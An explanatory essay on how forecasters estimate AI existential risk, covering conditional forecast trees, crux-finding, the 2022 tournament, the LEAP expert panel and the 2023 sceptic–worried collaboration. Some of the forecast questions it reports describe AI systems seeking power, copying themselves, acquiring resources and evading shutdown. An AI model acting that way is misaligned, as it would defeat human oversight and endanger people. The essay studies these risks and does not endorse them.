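The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version on its crowd-forecasting site, Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick started with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether tensions between the US and China rose and whether the American AI industry boomed (*Future Indices*, 2020). They broke each scenario into trends that would precede it and chose measurable quantities to represent each trend. For US–China tensions, they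 used measures of trade, visas, public opinion and military flights.

The crowd then forecast each quantity, and CSET compared the forecast with a projection from past data. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. CSET divided this difference by the projection's confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. The other three quantities scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for tensions was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would have raised the average to 0.8.

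The forecasts were evidence against the scenario in which tensions eased. They were less helpful in distinguishing the other two, which differed on whether companies would invest more in AI. But CSET's staff had decided which trends predicted which scenario, and nobody forecast how likely a scenario would be if a trend continued. A reader could therefore see that trade was likely to fall sharply, but not how much that should change their mind about the scenarios.

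A later CSET study came closer to locating a disagreement. CSET asked 17 experts and policymakers about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, and divided them by whether they expected it to improve. It then looked for "forecast disagreements", about what would happen, and "factor disagreements", about what effect it would have. These roughly correspond to disagreements over P(C) and P(U|C).

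The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three quantities: public confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. A crowd of nearly 400 forecasters sided with the less optimistic group on all three. Among the factors, the groups disagreed most about whether a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would, and nobody in the other group did. The crowd could help settle how much big companies would earn, but a better revenue forecast would not show whether rich companies are willing to take defence contracts.

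### Building a tree

The Forecasting Research Institute's method adds the conditional forecasts that *Future Indices* lacked. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question (U), whether AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100.

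The interviewee then named an event, usually by 2030, that they thought was at least 10% likely and would change this forecast a lot. They gave a new forecast of U supposing it happened. Still supposing this, they named a second event, perhaps by 2050, and then a third. The 10% minimum could apply to an event's probability given the earlier events, so a whole path could be very unlikely. If three events each had a 10% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

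Question writers turned these ideas into 75 questions, though they left some unfinished. One interviewee had imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives in some administrative domain, followed by an inadequate response. The writers turned this into five tests, and meeting any one of them by 2030 would count as a "yes". One test was that AI systems block at least 1% of a country's population from accessing much of their money for a year. Another was that they stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from voting in a national election. These tests are another example of Tetlock's trade-off. They are fairly rigorous, but they omit the inadequate response, and a bank's ordinary use of fraud-detection software could meet the first one.

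Eight superforecasters, all of whom put U below or around 1%, spent about a minute on each question. Five colleagues of the researchers guessed which questions worried experts would find informative. The researchers used both sets of answers to choose a shorter list, and added two low-ranked questions at random as a check. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, estimating P(C) and P(U|C). Eleven worried experts answered three or six questions each. The researchers ranked the questions by average POM, the share of a person's uncertainty about U that they expect the answer to remove.

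To build a tree, the researchers then asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions.

### The questions that scored best

The superforecasters compared 13 of the interview questions with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions dated up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). The elevenfold difference for 2050 to 2070 was not statistically significant (p = .10).

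These are the average POM values for the superforecasters' five highest-scoring questions and three others that the experts rated highly:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
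| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down a costly AI system that seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and affordable to make (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
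| AI matches human intelligence (2040, platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Individual opinions strongly affected the two highest scores in the superforecasters' column. One person gave the blocked-access event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, half of that person's extinction risk came from scenarios in which this event happened, and the question's POM for them was 25%. Three of the others would not have changed their forecasts. Without that one person's answer, the question's average would fall to about 0.5%, and the interview questions' ninefold advantage would shrink by about a third.

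The superforecasters agreed more that the pathogen question was informative than they did about any other question, although its POM was no higher than 5.2% for any of them. The result for the question about shutting down a power-seeking system was also fairly robust. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, it scored higher than other questions from its period 87% of the time.

The platform questions were a weak comparison because people on those sites choose questions that interest them. The chess question, for example, which scored 0.00%, was not written to predict extinction. Still, the result shows that popularity is a poor guide for finding warning signs. The interviews also produced a different mix of topics, with harms from AI receiving 20% of the category labels, compared with 7% on the platforms.

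### Two camps, two diagrams

The superforecasters' simplified tree branches first on whether experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030, then on whether AI kills over a million people by 2050 without an effective response. The tree starts from a 0.94% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both events would happen, in which case their forecast would rise to 6.2%. That branch therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total risk. If neither event happened, the forecast would roughly halve. In the full tree, the forecast would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

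The starting figure is somewhat misleading. The same group averaged 0.25% in July 2023, and by the survey in early 2024 one member had gone from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%. With seven people answering, those changes would raise the average to at most about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities of the sixteen combinations separately from the forecasts of U within them, which turned two experts' 9% into 25% in an earlier example.

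The experts' diagram starts with their forecast of 17%. That forecast would rise to about 32% if AI systems blocked many people's access to money, voting or other essentials by 2030, and would fall to about 10% if no developer had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050. The diagram puts three separate questions together but isn't a true conditional tree, because nobody asked the experts about combinations of events. A reader therefore can't follow a path through it to find what the experts would forecast at the end.

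On two of the questions, the two groups' risk estimates would move in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI to mean there would be no AGI at all. The experts presumably pictured a world with unaligned AGI. If experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible, the superforecasters' estimates would nearly double and the experts' would fall by a fifth. Only four to six experts answered each question, so noise could explain some of these differences.

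The question about aligned AGI would be clearer if it were split into whether AGI will exist by 2070 and whether it will be aligned if it does. The answers would show whether the camps disagree about AGI's arrival or its alignment.

### Finding the step where two forecasts part

In the 2023 exercise by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the worried camp put it at 88%, but their forecasts of an existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. If such a catastrophe requires powerful AI, each camp's conditional risk is its forecast of catastrophe divided by its forecast of powerful AI. Replacing one camp's forecast with the other's, one step at a time, then shows which step produces the gap.

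| | P(powerful AI) | P(catastrophe\|powerful AI) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 90% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Worried camp | 88% | 23% | 20% |
| Sceptics with the worried camp's first step | 88% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics with the worried camp's second step | 90% | 23% | 20% |

Adopting the worried camp's view on whether powerful AI will arrive changes almost nothing for the sceptics. Adopting its view of what happens next closes the whole gap. The same result comes from dividing the worried camp's numbers by the sceptics':

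20/0.12 ≈ (88/90) × (22.7/0.133), or 167 ≈ 0.98 × 170.

The first factor is slightly below 1 because the sceptics are a little more confident that powerful AI will arrive. In a longer chain of necessary steps, each step has its own factor, and the largest disagreement is at the step whose factor is furthest from 1.

The table combines group medians only for illustration, and perhaps nobody in either camp holds that combination of forecasts. The assumption that catastrophe requires powerful AI matters less, because if the worried camp gave a 5% chance of catastrophe without powerful AI, its conditional risk would still be 22%.

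Two people with these forecasts would gain little from arguing about whether powerful AI is coming. The next branch of their tree should divide what happens after it arrives, perhaps by whether some systems seek power and whether people stop them. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree mostly about the earlier question of whether powerful AI is coming, so people debating them would do better to start there.

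### How far to trust the trees

The ninefold advantage is based on eight sceptics, all of whom had already spent a long time discussing AI risk with people worried about it, so it may not hold for others. The experts rated only two platform questions, and the one about AI matching human intelligence ranked third among the thirteen questions they rated.

The screening was also unreliable. The researchers picked a question about AI systems making purchases by themselves at random from the low-ranked half, yet it had the second-highest POM among the experts of any question with a 2030 date. Some of the 62 questions left out of the comparison might have done better than those included. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference in average POM between any two questions within either camp.

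The superforecasters' top question would also be a poor early warning, because a government would already know something was wrong if AI had killed more than a million people. The question still indicates how much harm some sceptics would have to see before worrying seriously about extinction. The pathogen question is more useful for early warning because it is about whether people could cause a disaster, before anyone has done so.

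Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the trial, questioned why experts would be so much more worried after a warning shot. Such an event might frighten leaders into taking the risk seriously and so make extinction less likely. The question about a million deaths partly avoids this problem because it applies only if the response is ineffective. For the question about blocked access, forecasters must guess how people would respond, so two forecasters could give different answers because they disagree about politics rather than AI.

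It is not yet known whether people would change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the answers to the 2030 questions are known. One superforecaster's estimate rose from 1% to 4.2% within months, before they had seen how any tree turned out. Events outside the trees, or thinking through the combinations, may affect forecasts as much as the events in the trees. Many of the forecasters also struggled at first to give logically consistent answers.

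The work also takes a lot of effort. Experts were happy to suggest events but much less willing to spend time judging questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future and propose using language models for some of the work.

### Letting language models write the questions

Researchers have begun to automate parts of the process. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) presents a system that writes forecasting questions and determines their answers, and suggests that extending it to conditional questions is perhaps the most promising next step. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tries different prompts for getting language models to name cruxes. One prompt has the model challenge every claim it makes and then list the factual questions that would split forecasters into camps.

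*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured how beliefs actually changed, which the 2024 trial could not do. It took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and had eight language models write one crux for each. The models could read up to ten news articles per question, and every crux had to have an answer within a particular 30-day period. Another model then searched the news for the answer and when it became known.

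The score compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after it. The value of information for a single crux depends on both possible answers, but prices show only what traders believed after the answer that occurred, so it can't be calculated from them. However, the average of KL(price after, price before) over many cruxes is an unbiased estimate of their average value, provided the prices behave like consistent probabilities. For example, a rise from 40% to 55% scores 0.066 with logarithms to base 2. Cruxes too vague to resolve scored zero.

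More capable models wrote more informative cruxes, with a correlation of 0.90 across the eight models, and the better models' cruxes improved other forecasters' predictions on average. But even the best performers (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) did only slightly better than a baseline based on random timing, and the weaker models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. The baseline matters because KL can't be negative, so ordinary price changes earn points even when they are unrelated to the crux. Most of the best models' scores may come from such changes. The measure can also underrate a good crux if traders anticipate the answer and the price moves days earlier.

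CruxBench scored separate questions about fairly near events, using an active market whose prices moved when traders changed their minds. A tree about extinction by 2100 also needs forecasts for combinations of events, most of which will never happen, so market prices can't be used to check those branches.

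## What have forecasts reported by group shown about AI risk?

Most published forecasts of AI risk give only a median for each group of forecasters rather than a tree. The best-known come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* bases the experts' claim to knowledge about the future on their study of the threats, and the superforecasters' claim on their forecasting record.

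### A tournament meant to produce agreement

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated before everyone forecast again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an outside study that draws on the results, most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

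The organisers also offered prize money for explanations that helped other people forecast accurately. They could reward accuracy on questions due to resolve within a few years, but not on questions about 2100. For the latter they used reciprocal scoring, a method Tetlock and colleagues had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, in which each forecaster predicts what other forecasters will answer and earns more for being close. If everyone else is looking for the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to look for it too. However, a forecaster who thinks the others are wrong earns money by predicting their mistake.

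These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Morris reports, in an article written with the institute, that participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

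The design may have contributed too. One superforecaster complained afterwards that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions instead of focusing it on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. The groups may also have understood each other well and still held different models of the world.

### What one number would have hidden

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explained why it reported the groups separately. He said both groups might be wrong, but readers would have a set of reference probabilities and could say where their own views differed.

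A pooled figure would have been much less useful for this. The average of the two extinction medians is 1.7%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%. Readers could have mistaken either figure for the considered view of 169 people after four months of debate. A median of everyone's answers would also have depended on how many AI specialists the organisers happened to invite.

The separate medians also give a rough idea of where the groups part. Extinction requires a catastrophe, so dividing the second row of the table by the first gives the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. It is 25% for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters. The ratio between their extinction forecasts then splits into two factors:

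7.9 ≈ 5.6 × 1.4.

Most of the gap between the groups' forecasts comes from disagreement about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and little of it is about whether anyone would survive if that happened. This calculation uses group medians, so it may not describe any one person's reasoning.

The groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 more researchers, among the different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. They would therefore have given similar advice to a funder with a little more money to spend, despite the eightfold gap.

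The second decimal place of 0.38% means little. Among members of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. Experts and superforecasters are probably more consistent, but very small probabilities are hard for anyone to judge.

### Which group has been more accurate?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

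Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is good evidence for pooling forecasts on questions researchers can score.

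The groups differed more on AI. The table gives the probability each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
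| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students. The median expert expected an AI system to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Both worked from the ordinary text of the problems within the contestants' time limits. The competition's markers graded Google's answers, and OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's.

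The experts' advantage on AI may not come from better judgment in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but only AI moved quickly. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters forecast that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air and the experts forecast 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

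Other records of AI forecasts show a similar but less clear pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

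Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on computer use and software repair. They were 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. These forecasters were also predicting less far ahead than the tournament's participants.

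### From 2025 to 2100

The experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than most people expected, so together they favour the experts by perhaps three to one. A reader who started with no preference and multiplied the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which greatly overstates the evidence. The results are also evidence only about which group better judges how fast AI improves, not about which to believe on extinction.

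The disagreement about 2100 is only partly about how fast AI will advance. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and at 1% if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. So even a superforecaster who completely conceded the argument about speed might still give only a third of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics competition provides almost no evidence about either.

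The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether more accurate participants held different views about 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and forecasts of long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test used only 38 questions, many about quantities that change slowly, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, the results as of 2025 give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more.

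Early results can also make the group that expects faster change look better than it will later. A breakthrough in 2025 immediately counts against people who expected it in 2035, but a forecast that something will happen by 2035 can't be proven wrong until then.

Morris points out that many of the tournament's short-term questions were also poor tests, because groups that disagreed about 2100 gave similar answers to them. Some of the remaining questions should be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

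### The panel in 2026

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more current source, and has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel includes 339 experts. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

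In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, with a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

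The table adds other results from that survey, run in April and May 2026, and one from the next survey, run in May and June. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, measures the software tasks in the first two rows by how long a human expert takes to complete them.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
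| Longest tasks completed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The superforecasters' percentages in this survey are consistent with a group of 53 people, so each person accounts for nearly two percentage points. Still, the order of the groups has changed since 2022, and the superforecasters now expect faster progress on software tasks than the experts do.

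Experts and superforecasters have also revised their views more than the public has. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute compared answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both the first survey and this one, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose from 7.18 to 7.25.

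On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole of 2026 and came within half an hour of the other two medians. Because the record can only rise, all three medians look more likely to be too low than too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes its next survey, which again asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so the difference doesn't show that anyone has become less worried.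 The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the groups still disagree as much as they did in 2022.

The survey also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as such a restriction, because the company had already released the models.

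The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP's June and July 2026 forecasts of AI's benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with faster progress, but the difference was smaller. The three groups therefore differ on what the same AI would achieve, as well as on when they expect it.

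### Faster AI or larger effects?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examined that distinction. Its respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, looking 5 and 25 years ahead. All the groups expected AI to become substantially more capable.

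A respondent's overall forecast of economic growth combines the chance they give highly capable AI with the growth they expect with and without it, as in a conditional tree. Suppose one economist gives highly capable AI a 30% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2% without it, for an overall forecast of 3.2%. Another gives it a 40% chance but expects only 2.5% growth with it and 2% without it, for an overall forecast of 2.2%. If the first economist adopted the second's probability, the first's forecast would rise to 3.6%, widening the gap. If the first instead adopted the second's growth expectations, the forecast would fall to about 2.2%, nearly closing the gap.

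Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts among its sources. They found that the experts' forecasts differed mainly because of different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave much of the dispute among economists unresolved. Economists need evidence on questions such as how quickly firms reorganise around new technology and which jobs people keep.

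The finding resembles that of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, in which the two camps mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive but disagreed about what would follow. The similarity is limited, because someone can expect AI to transform the economy without expecting it to kill anyone.

The groups also differed over policy. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported those measures and broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

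### Job descriptions or schools of thought?

"Expert" and "superforecaster" describe how people qualified for a study. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, which didn't require any particular view of AI, so the title doesn't explain why its holders would expect powerful AI to be safe.

LEAP's own results suggest that the labels explain little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), superforecasters and experts differed on few questions, and there were no systematic differences between professions. Yet individuals disagreed widely. The variation in a panel's forecasts has two parts:

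total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

If half a panel expects 20, the other half expects 40, and each person's own forecast has a standard deviation of 10, then the variance between panelists and the variance within each forecast are both 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the total variance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that disagreement accounted for about the same share, and a group median shows none of it.

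Quoting a single "superforecasters' view" of a hard programming test would hide the spread within the group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the panel's median forecasts as low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030.

Group differences can also come from recruitment. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has treated AI as a major threat for years, so some of the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may reflect where the organisers recruited their experts.

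The group labels are still useful because the 2022 gap didn't result from sorting people by their answers. They also let researchers test whether subject knowledge or a forecasting record better predicts accuracy, and so far the two have predicted it about equally well.

The economic study offers a better way to find schools of thought, which is to group people by what they expect to happen once AI is highly capable. LEAP could do the same for AI risk, since it already asks for forecasts under slow and rapid progress, and its panellists wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys. This could place an economist and a superforecaster in the same school if both expect governments to react to early disasters, and separate two computer scientists who disagree about that.

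## What did sceptics and worried experts learn by looking for cruxes together?

Participants in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely about AI when it ended. Critics suggested that the superforecasters might never have properly heard the case for AI risk, or that the experts might have spent too long among people who agreed with them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these ideas in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people to argue only about AI for eight weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues called the project an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

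The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. For the other camp, the researchers wanted eleven people who would probably forecast above 10% and could explain why. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch AI. Several of them also had good public records on short-range forecasts.

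The ultimate question, U, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

### From 250 ideas to four questions

The researchers asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Part of the difference came from the sceptics' extra preparation. They read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency,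 a British government funder. The worried participants had no equivalent preparation on the case for scepticism.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. Moderators guided about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where the moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative.

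Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, which participants answered after roughly ten minutes' thought. This produced 33 questions. Participants spent about an hour on each of four more questions, which covered AI regulation, dangerous capabilities, two escalating disasters caused by AI, and explosive economic growth.

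### Small movements, often for outside reasons

These were the forecasts of U at the beginning and end of the project:

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five points, almost entirely because the worried camp's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the worried camp.

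Events outside the project seem to explain much of the fall in the worried camp's estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six gave the political response as a reason for becoming less worried. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, 25% to 20% and 21% to 18%, together accounting for about three-quarters of the fall in the camp's mean. But the one who started at 60% said politics was only part of the reason. Of the others, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

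The two camps nearly overlapped, with the highest sceptic finishing at 2% and the lowest worried participant at 2.4%, far below the 10% the researchers had expected when recruiting. But typical members of the two camps still disagreed deeply. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 1%, while the median worried participant put it at 32%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

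### Could each side state the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, starting with misunderstanding. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. The worried participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many separate failures, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the worried participants thought alignment was a hard technical problem and that competition would make developers careless.

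However, the sceptics' version of the worried camp's case left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that this claim came first on the worried camp's own list. It may be the argument the sceptics most needed to understand, because it reverses their own reasoning about the many steps to extinction.

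The test was also fairly easy. The researchers themselves judged whether the lists matched, and a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. In a harder test, members of each camp would try to pick out imitations mixed in with real summaries. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. Seven sceptics and six worried participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three worried participants were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

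### Events before 2030

The second explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen by 2030. If that were the main cause of their disagreement, they should largely agree about AI risk once both supposed that a particular event had happened.

The median worried participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment, while the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet learning the answer would not change either group's median forecast of the catastrophe (U).

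The table shows the median POM for some of the most informative questions. POM is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect a question's answer to remove.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
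| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts chosen by the worried camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign of new evidence. If someone whose judgment you trust becomes alarmed, they have probably seen something alarming. But this trust mostly stayed within each camp. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the alignment researchers' views would not change their forecasts at all if the researchers became less worried. One explained, "They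 seem to think very differently to me."

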